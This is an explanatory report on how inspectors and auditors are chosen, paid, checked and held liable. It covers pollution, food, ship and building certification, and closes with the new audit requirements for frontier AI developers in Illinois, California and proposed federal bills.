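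The researchers' evidence on the separate parts of the new system is weaker than their main result. Reported pollution at plants in the new system fell through the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when auditors began to be paid for accuracy. This is consistent with auditors measuring more carefully once their pay depended on it. But some of the jump may be due to other changes. The researchers also showed auditors how the first year's readings would have scored and allocated plants to auditors again, and the number of audit firms in the new system rose from 18 to 27.

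Backchecks alone may also have improved reporting. Auditors working under the old system reported more accurately when the colleges had recently rechecked one of their plants, probably because they realised their work under that system might be checked too. Duflo and colleagues call this evidence tentative, but it suggests that a higher d can improve reports even when the client still chooses and pays the auditor.

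Higher pay seems to make reports more honest only if someone also rechecks them. Duflo and colleagues cite Di Tella and Schargrodsky's study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires, in which higher wages reduced corruption only when there was a reasonable chance of an audit. In Gujarat, the same firms reported differently under the two systems, so more money alone did not make auditors more honest.

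The best evidence on the effect of how auditors are assigned comes from Italy, where mayors used to choose the auditors who checked their towns' accounts. A 2011 reform replaced their choice with random assignment. The reform was part of an austerity package whose other measures took effect at once, but each town switched to random assignment only when its existing auditor's term ended (Accounting Today, *Study finds selecting auditors randomly leads to financial improvement*). In *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, Vannutelli (2022) used those different dates to compare towns that had switched with towns that had not yet switched.

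Towns with randomly assigned auditors had larger surpluses and repaid more debt, and the improvement lasted. It was greatest where the risk that a mayor had captured the auditor was highest before the reform, as we would expect if s mattered. This is evidence for random assignment on its own, without the accuracy pay or backchecks used in Gujarat. However, Vannutelli's main results concern the towns' finances, so they are less direct evidence of whether the auditors' reports became more accurate. A town's finances could also have improved because its mayor expected a stricter auditor.

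The improvement was also larger where the auditors had more expertise, and Vannutelli sees a possible trade-off between an auditor's independence and knowledge. An auditor chosen by the mayor may know the town well and notice things a stranger would miss. Duflo and colleagues make a similar point about financial audits, where a new auditor first has to learn the client's books. They suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year in such cases. Turkey's electronic assignment of building inspectors could also be used to test for this trade-off, because some buildings are much harder to inspect than others.

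Gujarat's board kept much of the experimental design. J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* describes guidelines that require random assignment of auditors and rechecks of their work. The development research funder 3ie (2019), which helped pay for the experiment, dates the revised scheme to January 2015 and adds that auditors receive a predetermined fee. Duflo and colleagues warned that the experiment's effects could weaken if backcheckers began colluding with auditors, and a permanent scheme gives the two groups more time to get to know one another than the two-year experiment did.

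### Cars, factories and food plants

Studies of existing markets cover far more inspections than the Gujarat study, but the clients and certifiers in them had already chosen each other. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) used 28 million vehicle emissions tests from more than 11,000 facilities to examine whether facilities with more competitors were more lenient with drivers. Those facilities passed cars at higher rates and were more likely to lose the customers they failed.

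A high pass rate in places with many garages could just mean that cars there are newer. The lost customers are better evidence, because they come close to measuring s. But drivers with many garages nearby may switch more often whether their cars pass or fail. To isolate the effect of failing a car, we would need to compare how often drivers returned to the same garage after a fail and after a pass, and see whether the gap was wider where there was more competition.

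Bennett and colleagues argue that competition is especially likely to encourage illegal leniency when rules restrict price competition. A garage that can't offer a cheaper test has few ways to attract drivers besides offering an easier one. The English panel's set fees for building control would carry this risk during the transition, because firms could still compete by being easy to deal with. Set fees are much safer once clients no longer choose the firm that inspects them.

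*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2015) comes closer to measuring the effect of payment itself. It analysed nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at supplier factories. The audits covered nearly 6,000 suppliers around the world, according to an earlier version of the study, *What shapes the gatekeepers?* Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit.

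Part of that difference may come from differences between the factories. Buyers may be more willing to pay for audits of suppliers they already distrust, and those suppliers probably have more violations. The researchers in Gujarat avoided this problem by choosing plants at random and measuring pollution again.

Auditors in the supply-chain study also reported fewer violations when they had less training or experience. Commercial pressure probably doesn't explain that, so changing who pays would leave part of the problem unsolved. Auditors who had visited a factory before reported fewer violations as well. They may have grown friendly with the managers, or the factory may have fixed the problems they found last time. Rules that rotate auditors, such as the American 13-month limit for auditors of foreign food producers, help only in the first case and may waste the auditor's knowledge of the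 factory in the second.

In a wider review, *The Integrity of Private Third-Party Compliance Monitoring*, Short and Toffel conclude that monitors tend to be more lenient when they have a long relationship with the firm they audit, face more competition, or can sell it other services. An auditor that also sells consulting to the firm risks losing that work as well as the next audit if it is strict.

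There is some evidence that food manufacturers shop for lenient certifiers. *Choosing Certifiers* (Bar and Zheng, 2019) studied audits under the British Retail Consortium's food safety standard, which manufacturers in many countries use. It treated a large share of high grades in a certification firm's recent audits as a sign of leniency, and found that manufacturers were more likely to choose firms that gave more high grades. An earlier version, *Leniency and Loyalty in the Choice of Certifiers* (2016), concluded that these choices give certifiers an incentive to grade leniently.

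Differences between clients complicate this measure, as they do the rankings of classification societies. A well-run manufacturer might choose a certifier for its experience with similar plants, which would look like certifier shopping in the data. Backchecks of plants that received the same grade from different certifiers would help distinguish the two. If plants with an A from a generous certifier turned out dirtier than plants with an A from other certifiers, leniency would be the likely reason.

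Buyers also learn little from the grades. According to AAEA, an association of agricultural economists, 85 per cent of the grades that American sites received under the standard between 2011 and 2015 were As, the highest available. Manufacturers also tended to return to the certifier they had used the year before, and to choose one nearby. This loyalty has mixed effects on the certifier's incentive to be honest. A client who stays for many years pays more in total, which raises F, but one who stays out of habit may not leave over one bad grade, which lowers s.

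Zheng and Bar (2023) found in *Certifier competition and audit grades* that manufacturers get lower grades on average at their first certification. They say this is consistent with certification improving safety, as plants learn what the standard requires. Auditors who become more lenient as they get to know a plant would produce the same pattern, so again someone would have to recheck the plants to tell which explanation is right. Large producers with several sites also got better grades than small ones. They may run cleaner plants, but they also bring a certifier more business, which could make it more lenient.

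### When a false pass is seldom exposed

Pollution audits are easier to test by experiment than building or ship inspections. At plants under Gujarat's old system, more than 40 per cent of readings were actually over the limit, and a second inspector could measure the same pollutant at the same outlet about ten days later. Fires in tall buildings and breaks in ships' hulls are rare, so a false pass may stay hidden for decades.

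The temptation should therefore be stronger where disasters are rare. In the invented example, suppose that only an accident can expose a false pass, and that the chance of an accident is 1 in 10,000 rather than 1 in 100. Honest reporting would then be more profitable only if exposure would lose the certifier more than £300 million. No plausible damage to its reputation could be that large, because a firm can't lose more than it is worth.

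Conscience probably works in the other direction. A mechanic who passes a smoky car can tell himself that one car makes no difference, but few surveyors would pass a ship they expected to break up. However, surveyors rarely expect that, as with the thinning steel on the Erika. When a fault has only a small chance of causing a disaster, a certifier can persuade himself that the repair can safely wait, and a client who wants the certificate today will encourage him.

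Backchecks by a second inspector can help because they look for faults before an accident happens. They work well for corroded steel, which another surveyor can measure, and for missing fire barriers if someone checks before the wall is closed. They work much less well when both inspectors lack the same knowledge. For example, another officer with John Hoban's training could easily have approved the cladding at Grenfell Tower.

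Serious faults may also be too rare for rechecks to identify bad certifiers quickly. If a firm does 50 jobs a year and wrongly passes one in 100, rechecking a fifth of its jobs would catch it only about once in ten years, even if the rechecks found every fault. In Gujarat, false readings were so common that a few visits could show which auditors to trust.

Regulators could instead score certifiers on smaller, more common faults, but a certifier can catch those and still miss serious ones, as happened in the Jensen Farms audit. It may be better to plant serious faults. Rahman (2012), a theoretical paper cited by Duflo and colleagues, proposed that whoever employs a monitor should sometimes change conditions at random and see whether the monitor reports it. A building regulator could put a fire test report for the wrong insulation into a set of plans, then withdraw it before anyone ordered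 the material. This would raise d before any fire occurred, but only for the kinds of fault the regulator thought to plant.

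## Did legal liability and insurance keep certifiers careful?

Lawsuits can raise L, the amount a certifier loses when somebody discovers a false pass. If a classification society had to pay for every oil spill that a proper survey would have prevented, it would have good reason to check for thin steel before letting a ship sail. An insurer covering those claims would also want careful surveys, and could charge careless societies more or refuse to cover them. Governments would need fewer inspectors, because victims and insurers would do much of the policing.

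Whether liability keeps a certifier careful depends on how much of the harm it expects to pay for. Suppose, with invented figures, that an extra check costs a firm £2,000 and cuts the chance of a £50 million loss by one in 10,000. The check prevents £5,000 of harm on average. If victims can recover their losses from the firm half the time, the check saves the firm £2,500 on average and is still worth making. But if the firm has only £4 million to lose, the saving falls to £200, and a contract that caps damages at £1 million reduces it to £50. Even if the firm can pay in full and has no cap, a 20-year wait for the judgment cuts the £2,500 to about £940 at a discount rate of 5 per cent. Insurance weakens the incentive further unless the premium depends on how well the firm inspects.

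### Two spills and the test of recklessness

French courts convicted RINA of causing pollution in the Erika case and made it pay. They also convicted the owner's representative, the president of the company that managed the ship, and Total, the oil company that had chartered the ship. ITIC, which insures shipping professionals, reports that the courts' experts thought RINA should have been able to detect the ship's corrosion during its 1999 surveys.

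Compensation was a separate question because a 1992 convention on oil spills directs claims to the shipowner, who must carry insurance. The convention protects various other parties unless they caused the damage recklessly, knowing that it would probably result. The trial court had held that it protected none of the defendants, according to the CML CMI Database, a collection of maritime rulings. On 25 September 2012 the Court of Cassation decided that RINA could claim this protection in principle but had lost it by acting recklessly, according to the IOPC Funds (2013), which compensate victims of oil spills.

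The defendants were jointly and severally liable, so a claimant could recover the full amount from any one of them. RINA had already paid €30 million and Total €171 million. Without a co-defendant as rich as Total, the victims might have got much less, or RINA might have had to pay much more. The Institut français de la mer's *Arrêt Erika* (2012) criticised the court for reading international law in a very French way and for rejecting its Advocate General's advice, which it rarely does.

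Less than four weeks earlier, Spain had lost its suit against the American Bureau of Shipping (ABS) over the Prestige. Spain had been able to sue in New York, for about $5 billion, because the United States had not joined the convention, as Conflict of Laws' *ABS not responsible for the Prestige disaster* explains. ITIC reports that the trial judge refused to hold that a society owed a duty to every coastal state that the ships it classified might harm, because she thought this would be an "unwarranted expansion" of liability.

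In *Reino de España v. American Bureau of Shipping* (2012), the Second Circuit appeals court assumed, without deciding, that ABS owed Spain a duty not to be reckless, and found too little evidence that ABS had breached it. Spain had conceded that classification societies should be exempt from ordinary negligence claims. It had also argued that American law applied because the wrongdoing took place at ABS's headquarters in Houston, so it had to show that executives there were reckless, not just that a surveyor in China or Dubai was careless.

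Much of Spain's evidence came from ABS's own attempts at reform. After the Erika sank, ABS proposed that two surveyors attend the major surveys of older tankers, and said such changes were needed immediately. The rule took effect on 1 July 2001, about six weeks after the Prestige's last five-yearly survey. ABS also proposed requiring a computer analysis to predict where old hulls would weaken, but other societies did not agree. ABS's subsidiary had already run this analysis on two tankers built to the same plans as the Prestige. ABS did not pass the results to the Prestige's surveyors because it thought each ship's cargoes and routes affected its hull differently.

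The judges reasonably declined to treat a proposal for stricter rules as proof that the old ones were reckless. Otherwise, a classification society that saw a weakness in its rules would have a legal reason to keep quiet about it. Other evidence was more damaging to ABS, which had announced a review of its records on 900 ships more than 20 years old but never meaningfully carried it out. Spain also alleged that the Prestige's captain had faxed a warning about serious faults three months before the ship sank, but the fax was addressed to ABS's subsidiary, and the court found no evidence that it reached ABS itself.

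Both courts asked about recklessness but examined different people's conduct. The French courts could consider the surveyors' work on the ship, and their experts agreed on what had failed. In the Prestige case, Spain's choice of law had narrowed the case to decisions made in Houston, and investigators never agreed on why the hull failed.

American and English courts had long been reluctant to make classification societies pay for ordinary carelessness. In 1993 the Second Circuit rejected a cruise ship owner's claim against one society, ABS, noting that ABS had charged $85,000 and the owner wanted $264 million. In 1995 the House of Lords held that a society owed no duty to the owners of cargo lost on a ship that its surveyor had allowed to sail, partly because it feared that such a duty would add an expensive extra layer of insurance. Under a 2009 EU directive, a member state that has to pay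 for a society's negligence can recover the money from the society, but the two may agree in advance to a cap as low as €4 million for deaths and injuries and €2 million for damage to property.

### Can a certifier share a state's immunity?

Societies have another defence that building inspectors and food auditors lack. A state generally cannot be sued in another country's courts over its sovereign acts, and a society that issues certificates for a flag state can claim to share that protection. In 2006 the Al Salam Boccaccio 98, a ferry registered in Panama, sank in the Red Sea and more than 1,000 people died. Survivors and relatives sued the society RINA in Genoa, where it has its headquarters, and RINA argued that it shared Panama's immunity.

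When the Genoa court asked whether it could hear the case, the Court of Justice of the European Union answered in *LG and Others v Rina SpA* (2020) that acting for a state is not enough to give a society immunity. The society must have used public powers, which private parties do not have in their ordinary dealings with each other. The shipowner had paid RINA under a commercial contract to check the ship against rules that Panama interpreted. A ship that loses its certificate can't sail because the law forbids it, not because the society has made a sovereign decision. The EU court left the Italian judges to make the final check of these facts, and Italy's Supreme Court later allowed the claim to go ahead, according to Lloyd's List's *Compensation claim against Rina can be heard, Italian Supreme Court rules*.

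In 2019, the French Court of Cassation ruled differently in a case that France had brought against ABS over the Prestige. According to the CML CMI Database, the court thought a classification society could claim immunity for its statutory certificates but not for its classification work. ABS lost because France had complained only about its classification work. The distinction is difficult to apply when the same surveyor does both jobs on one visit.

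In September 2026, more than 20 years after the ferry sank, the Genoa court ruled against RINA and awarded over €60 million to about 700 people, PortNews' *Italian class society RINA ordered to pay €60m over Red Sea ferry* reported. The crew had sprayed water on a fire on the car deck, which made the ship lean to the right. The captain filled ballast tanks on the left to level it. Unusually, those tanks overflowed into the car deck instead of the sea, and the extra water capsized the ship. The judge found that RINA had failed to make known where the tanks drained, and that a warning in Italian had never been translated for the crew, according to Genova 24's *Naufragio del traghetto Boccaccio, il tribunale di Genova condanna il Rina* (2026). He listed 22 other kinds of negligence.

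The court's own experts wrote that RINA certainly did not make the ship capsize, but that its negligence had let a dangerous operator with a poor safety culture keep operating, according to *Negligenze del Rina. La perizia inguaia la multinazionale* (2026), an article on the claimants' website. The judge nevertheless treated RINA's negligence as a principal cause. RINA strongly disagrees and says that earlier proceedings blamed the owner and the captain. The ruling can still be appealed.

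€60 million is about one and a half times RINA's net profit for 2025, so liability on this scale would be hard for the company to ignore if the judgment stands. But Genova 24's *Naufragio Al Salam Boccaccio, Salerno (Rina)* (2020) reports that its chief executive, Ugo Salerno, said that year that the company was not worried at all and called the claim speculation. He was defending his company in public, and may have been more worried in private. Even so, any manager who made decisions about the ferry in the years before 2006 could have retired long before the judgment.

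France's claim against ABS has taken even longer. France sued in Bordeaux in April 2010 for €67.5 million, alleging negligent classification (IOPC Funds (2010)). In February 2025 the court decided that France had sued too late, because the oil spill convention allows only six years from the accident. In the same ruling, it rejected a claim by the international compensation fund. France and the fund have both appealed, and the fund argues that the time limit does not cover claims against third parties such as ABS (IOPC Funds (2025)).

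### The melon auditors settle

The people who fell ill from Jensen Farms' melons had never hired Primus, the auditing firm, so they could not sue it for breach of contract and had to show that it owed them a duty of care. Many American courts accept this duty when a firm takes on work that it should recognise as necessary to protect other people. The victim usually also has to show that careless work increased the danger, that the firm had taken over a duty its client owed, or that somebody relied on the work.

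The claimants' case was strongest on reliance, where they argued that the farm could not have sold its melons without high marks in the 2011 audit. Barfblog's *Hairnets and pole barns* reports that Primus replied that nobody had hired it to test for microbes, and that people would have bought and eaten the melons whatever score it gave. With the second defence, Primus came close to saying that the audit made no difference. That is hard to reconcile with the buyer's insistence on an audit, although the buyers' habit of ignoring recorded faults gives it some support.

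The grocery chain Kroger sued as well as the victims, claiming that Primus had misrepresented conditions at the farm. The Jensen brothers also sued the firm that had given them an audit score of 96 per cent. Bill Marler, whose law firm represented 50 victims, also blamed the distributor, Frontera. In *The Deadly 2011 Cantaloupe Listeria Outbreak*, he argued that Frontera should have corrected the farm's obvious failures itself instead of relying on a basic and negligently conducted audit.

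The farm had gone bankrupt, which gave the victims more reason to pursue the other defendants. The litigation involved more than 20 defendants and ended in a confidential settlement that included Kroger, a broker and an auditor. The claims against Primus and its subcontractor, Bio Food Safety, were dismissed as part of the settlement. No jury decided whether the auditors had owed consumers a duty, and other auditing firms could not learn how much the settlement had cost the auditor.

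### Building inspectors and later owners

English law gives most home buyers no claim against the inspector who approved their building. In *Murphy v Brentwood* (1990) the House of Lords held that a council was not liable in negligence to an owner whose house lost value because of a defect in it. Leaseholders at Herons Court, a block of flats in Hertfordshire, later sued their approved inspector, NHBC's building control company, under the Defective Premises Act 1972 instead. The Act requires anyone who takes on work "in connection with the provision of a dwelling" to do it properly.

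The Court of Appeal rejected their claim in 2019. It held that the Act covers people who contribute to creating a home, such as builders and architects, whereas an inspector only checks that their work meets the regulations. That is a reasonable reading of the Act, but it leaves a private inspector with little risk of being sued by the people who will live in the building. His client can sue him for breach of contract, but a developer who has sold all the flats seldom has a reason to. In 2022 Parliament greatly lengthened the time limits for claims under the Act, but it did not make inspectors liable under it.

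In February 2019 an Australian tribunal awarded the owners of the Lacrosse building in Melbourne more than A$5.7 million against the builder over a fire there. The builder recovered nearly all of it from its consultants. The tribunal held the private surveyor 33 per cent responsible, the fire engineer 39 per cent and the architect 25 per cent. The surveyor argued that other competent surveyors had approved similar panels, but the tribunal considered that common practice unreasonable. By contrast, the American judges in Spain's case against ABS had counted industry practice in ABS's favour. If courts excuse whatever is common practice, liability gives certifiers no reason to raise the industry's standard.

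### Insurers left instead of inspecting

The Australian ruling showed how much surveyors could owe for a careless approval, but by then insurers were already withdrawing cover. Professional indemnity policies usually cover claims made during the policy year, however old the work. An insurer that excludes cladding at the next renewal therefore also removes cover for buildings the surveyor approved ten years ago. By mid-2019 Australian surveyors could hardly find a policy without such an exclusion. Victoria, New South Wales and Queensland let surveyors keep working with these exclusions because construction would otherwise have stalled.

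Insurance exclusions had helped put New Zealand's private certifiers out of business by 2004, and England had the same problem after the Grenfell Tower fire. Approved inspectors in England needed insurance to practise, but insurers left the market or excluded fire safety claims, and some firms could not renew the required cover. Councils took over their unfinished jobs, as they did later when firms failed for other reasons. The Building Safety Act 2022 then ended the requirement for ministers to approve inspectors' insurance schemes.

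Insurers could have sent their own inspectors or offered lower premiums to firms that did well in backchecks. But better inspection takes years to reduce claims, and by then the firm may have moved to another insurer. Excluding the risk limits the insurer's exposure as soon as the policy renews. Insurers also had little information for setting premiums, because the defects were hidden and nobody had rechecked the work. Their withdrawal hurt careful inspectors as well as careless ones, and left owners with fewer people to claim from just as the defects became known.

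### New Zealand's councils pay for everyone else

New Zealand courts, unlike English courts, made councils liable to home owners for negligent inspections. The Privy Council, then the country's highest court, upheld this rule in 1996. Later rulings extended it to apartments and, in 2012, to other buildings. Liability was joint and several, so a council that was only partly to blame could have to pay all of the damages.

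Suppose a leaking house costs NZ$1 million to repair, and a court assigns 80 per cent of the blame to the builder and designer and 20 per cent to the council, which is close to the split New Zealand courts often chose. If the builder and designer still have money, the council pays $200,000. If both have gone out of business, it pays the full $1 million. Councils ended up paying for private firms' mistakes because many developers set up a separate company for each project and closed it afterwards, while councils could not close and could raise money from ratepayers.

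In August 2025 the government announced it would replace this system with proportionate liability, with legislation to follow in 2026. Each party would pay only its own share. In the example, the council would owe $200,000 however many other firms had failed, and the owner would lose the other $800,000 unless somebody had insured it. Ministers therefore also considered compulsory insurance and warranties. The plan relies on private insurers to cover a risk they refused to cover 20 years earlier, although building rules have improved since then.

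A council liable for only its own share would have a better incentive, since it would no longer pay more because a builder had closed his company. But the change would not make the builder more careful if he could still close his company before the claims arrived. The Law Commission had recommended in 2014 that New Zealand keep joint and several liability but cap what councils could owe. That would have protected ratepayers while letting owners recover more than the council's own share.

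### Did anyone become more careful?

RINA withdrew class from 22 ships by the end of March 2000, years before any court ruled against it. This is the clearest case of a certifier becoming stricter after a disaster. Fear of lawsuits may have played a part, but so may the public outcry and the risk that governments would stop recognising RINA. ABS faced similar pressure and proposed stricter rules, but never properly carried out its review of old ships. We can't separate the effect of liability from that of reputation in these cases.

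New Zealand provides better evidence because its councils had to pay. Ministers defended the 2025 reform partly by saying that fear of liability had made councils too cautious about approving sound buildings. If they are right, liability changed how councils inspect. But ministers may have overstated the effect because they wanted to change the law, and the new standards that councils have had to meet since 2004 may also have made them more cautious.

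The 2012 ruling offers a way to test this, because it exposed councils to claims over commercial buildings when their liability for houses was already settled. If refusals and extra inspections rose more for commercial buildings than for houses after 2012, liability would be a likely cause. Rechecking some of the refused plans would then show whether councils were finding more real faults or only refusing more doubtful work. It would also help to count how often councils asked an engineer to sign a statement vouching for the design, since that can shift liability to the engineer without the council checking the building more carefully.

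## Who will choose, pay and check the auditors of frontier AI developers?

Illinois's new law is the first in the United States to require audits of frontier AI developers. Each developer will choose and pay its own auditor, much as English builders and American food producers do. The law penalises a developer that skips its audit, but it has no penalty for an auditor who wrongly clears a developer. Auditors will therefore have less to fear than councils in New Zealand, which had to pay when they approved a bad building. Ministers there complained that this had made the councils too cautious.

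As of December 2026, no other state has followed Illinois. California passed two laws in September that regulate AI auditors but don't require anyone to hire one. New York requires no audit, and Virginia has only ordered a study. Several federal bills would go further than any state law, but Congress has passed none of them.

### Illinois requires an audit every year

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which Governor JB Pritzker signed in early July 2026, requires audits only of "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, with their affiliates, earned more than $500 million in the previous year. Each must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first meets the definition, whichever is later.

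Illinois will not license auditors or keep a list of approved ones. An auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with experts in the safety of frontier models, and the developer initially decides who meets that test. The state's attorney general could argue that an unqualified auditor did not satisfy the law, but only after the audit was over.

Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. These rules stop an auditor from owning shares in its client or earning a bonus for a clean report, but they don't prevent certifier shopping, because a developer that dislikes one year's report can hire a different auditor the next year. The law doesn't limit how long an auditor may keep a client. It also doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a firm that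 earns consulting fees from a developer may also audit it. The auditor must disclose its staff's conflicts of interest in the report.

The auditor is entitled to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer has published under the Act. The developer can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises, and can restrict note-taking and copying. Without notes, an auditor will find it hard to defend a critical finding later, or to show a second auditor how it reached a favourable one. The access clause refers only to "materials", so it does not expressly entitle the auditor to interview staff or run its own tests on a model, though an auditor could argue that some of this was necessary.

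### What the Illinois auditor examines

The audit mainly tests whether a developer has followed its own "frontier AI framework", a document that explains how it manages catastrophic risks. Each large developer must publish and follow one from 2028. The law defines catastrophic risks as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that gives expert help with a biological or similar weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control.

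The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the developer decides that a model is dangerous, how it protects unreleased models from theft and how it handles risks from using models internally. The developer chooses the thresholds. Suppose a framework says the company will not release a model that correctly answers more than 80 per cent of a set of questions about making a virus. The auditor can check that the company ran the test and obeyed the rule, but the company would comply even if 80 per cent were far too high.

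An auditor could still criticise the threshold, since the report must include a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls. But the report's main conclusion must be whether the developer "substantially complied", and it must explain any material deviation.

The Illinois law limits the audit to one section of the Act, which covers the framework, the reports published with new models, regular summaries of risks from internal use, and the ban on misleading statements about risk. The duty to report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours and the protection for whistleblowers are outside that section. An auditor would still look at the developer's procedures for incidents, because the framework has to describe them, but need not check that the company reported every incident on time. Summaries of the law tend to make the audit sound broader. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*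 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), for example, describes it as covering the Act's obligations.

Auditors must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". The standards usually called that were developed by accountants for financial accounts, and they give little guidance on judging whether a company tested a model properly. Much will depend on what auditors and developers agree is best practice before 2028.

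### Who reads the full report

The auditor gives its report to the developer, which then has 30 days to publish a copy and its own summary of the findings. The developer can black out parts of the report to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with the law. It has to describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit.

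State officials receive the redacted version too. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) found no provision explicitly giving any state body a right to the unredacted report. The Act's text supports this reading. The attorney general and the state's emergency management agency can ask the developer for access, but the developer can make the same kinds of redaction before complying.

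The legislators seem to have expected officials to obtain full reports in some cases, because the Act exempts any unredacted copy in the state's possession from freedom-of-information requests. The attorney general might get one through a lawsuit, for example, but would first need grounds to sue, and the best grounds might be in the redacted passages. A developer must keep the full report for as long as a model is in use and five years afterwards, so the evidence should at least still exist.

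A developer that has no audit, misleads the public about its compliance or breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company the Act covers, $1 million is about 0.2 per cent of annual revenue. Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties. The Act gives victims no right to sue over a violation, but they keep any claims they have under other laws.

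The law sets no deadline for finishing an audit, so the first audit reports may not appear until late 2028 or afterwards. The emergency management agency must send the legislature a report by January 2029, and the report may recommend changes to the Act. The agency may have few audits to learn from by then.

### California regulates auditors and requires no audits

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's two bills on the same day, CIO Dive reported. One creates a mark of quality for AI auditors, and the other creates a compulsory register for them.

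Under the first law, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to decide how an auditor can qualify as an independent verification organisation. It must consider whether applicants have enough technical experts, manage their conflicts of interest and are free of the client's control. It must also set up working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

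A designated organisation may charge the developer "reasonable market rates", but the fee can't depend on the result. The agency must write procedures for suspending or ending a designation for reasons such as misleading audit reports, poor records or lapses in cybersecurity. Each year the organisation must report to the agency and the legislature on its methods and on any funding change that affects its independence, but it doesn't have to send them the audits.

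No developer has to use one of these organisations. The main legal benefit of doing so is that, if somebody sues over harm from a model, an audit to a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Earlier drafts offered much more protection. One would have made certification a defence to liability, and a later one would have made courts presume that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. The final text gives developers less to gain from a lenient audit, but also less reason to pay for a strict one.

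The second law, set out in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), applies to more auditors. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering. Such an audit examines the controls a company needs to comply with state law. This would include checking that a developer follows its safety framework, which California already requires large developers to publish. A laboratory that only measured a model's capabilities would probably not need to register.

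Registered auditors may not assess their own work, so they cannot design a company's safety procedures and then audit them. They also may not assign anyone who held a relevant job at the client in the previous 12 months. The rule on moving from auditor to client is weaker. An individual may not seek or accept a job with the client during the audit, but may do so the day after it ends. Earlier drafts banned such moves for 12 months, but legislators dropped the ban.

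The auditor must tell the client what it could not examine and where its access was insufficient. This information would also be useful to the public, but the law requires the auditor to give the report only to the client. The auditor must also keep the documents that support its findings for ten years, so a developer that wanted one audit to serve both states might have to relax the limits on copying that Illinois permits.

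Anyone can report a registered auditor to the Government Operations Agency, which may then investigate and remove the auditor from the register. Before removing an auditor, the agency must give written notice and a chance to correct the problem or contest the decision. But the state accountancy board investigates complaints about accountants, and the law treats those who follow their profession's own rules as meeting its independence standards. Large accounting firms could therefore enter this market with few new obligations.

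California's agency depends on complaints to learn of bad audits, and neither state provides for routine checks of auditors' work. Outsiders will find it hard to complain about an audit that nobody has to publish. Employees of the auditing firm are better placed to complain, and AB 1405 protects them from retaliation if they report a violation.

### New York, the White House and the developers' promises

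New York nearly required audits before Illinois did. A version of its RAISE Act included an annual independent audit, but the final law dropped it. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), neither that law nor California's frontier AI act requires one. Both call for developers to explain how they use outside assessors, but let each developer decide how much assessment to buy.

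The White House has relied on voluntary commitments. In September 2026 six technology companies signed an accord with President Trump that includes an outside auditor. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported on 4 December that the White House's SI Force, which oversees its policy on "super intelligence", had given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. If the companies meet the deadline, the first auditors will start a year before Illinois requires any. Developers may well keep the same firms for Illinois, so the choices they make in these few weeks could shape the audit market for years.

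Anthropic and OpenAI also promised in September to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. An embedded evaluator could watch decisions as people made them, while an annual auditor sees mostly the records. But a company that invites evaluators voluntarily still chooses whom to invite and can end the arrangement.

### Federal bills

An early version of the federal proposals gave the government much more control over auditors than any state has. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes a draft from June under which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, would license auditing organisations. Developers would hire these auditors for two audits a year, plus extra ones whenever CAISI's director asked. The auditors would report to the director and judge whether a developer's framework was adequate, so they could object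 to the 80 per cent threshold in the earlier example. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), developers that broke the rules would face civil penalties and injunctions.

Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, turned part of that draft into the FRONTIER Act. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported its introduction in July. The bill would require independent audits and let the commerce secretary suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). OpenAI endorsed the bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

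Trahan began rewriting the bill in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors. It would override only weaker state laws, so Illinois could keep any stricter rules. Obernolte had not yet agreed to the changes.

Two rival proposals appeared within weeks. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, announced an outline that became a draft of the SAFE AI Act, and Senator Adam Schiff proposed the MONITOR Act. Hashim and colleagues write that both, like the revised FRONTIER Act, would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to organise evaluations of advanced models and would give the government power to block dangerous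 ones. Schiff's bill would require approval before every release of an advanced model.

Anthropic has circulated a draft bill, described in Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), that would require outside evaluators to register with the Commerce Department and regularly review each developer and its models. Evaluators who found an imminent risk of the most serious kinds would have to tell the department within 72 hours. No state law puts a similar duty on auditors, although American auditors of foreign food producers already have one. The bill would also override some state laws on outside evaluation, possibly including the Illinois audit.

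Another proposal, the American AI Security Act, would have the government do the checking itself. The bill, introduced on 10 November, would give the National Security Agency 30 days to review a model before release, with a possible 30-day extension. Its sponsor, Josh Gottheimer, thinks outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

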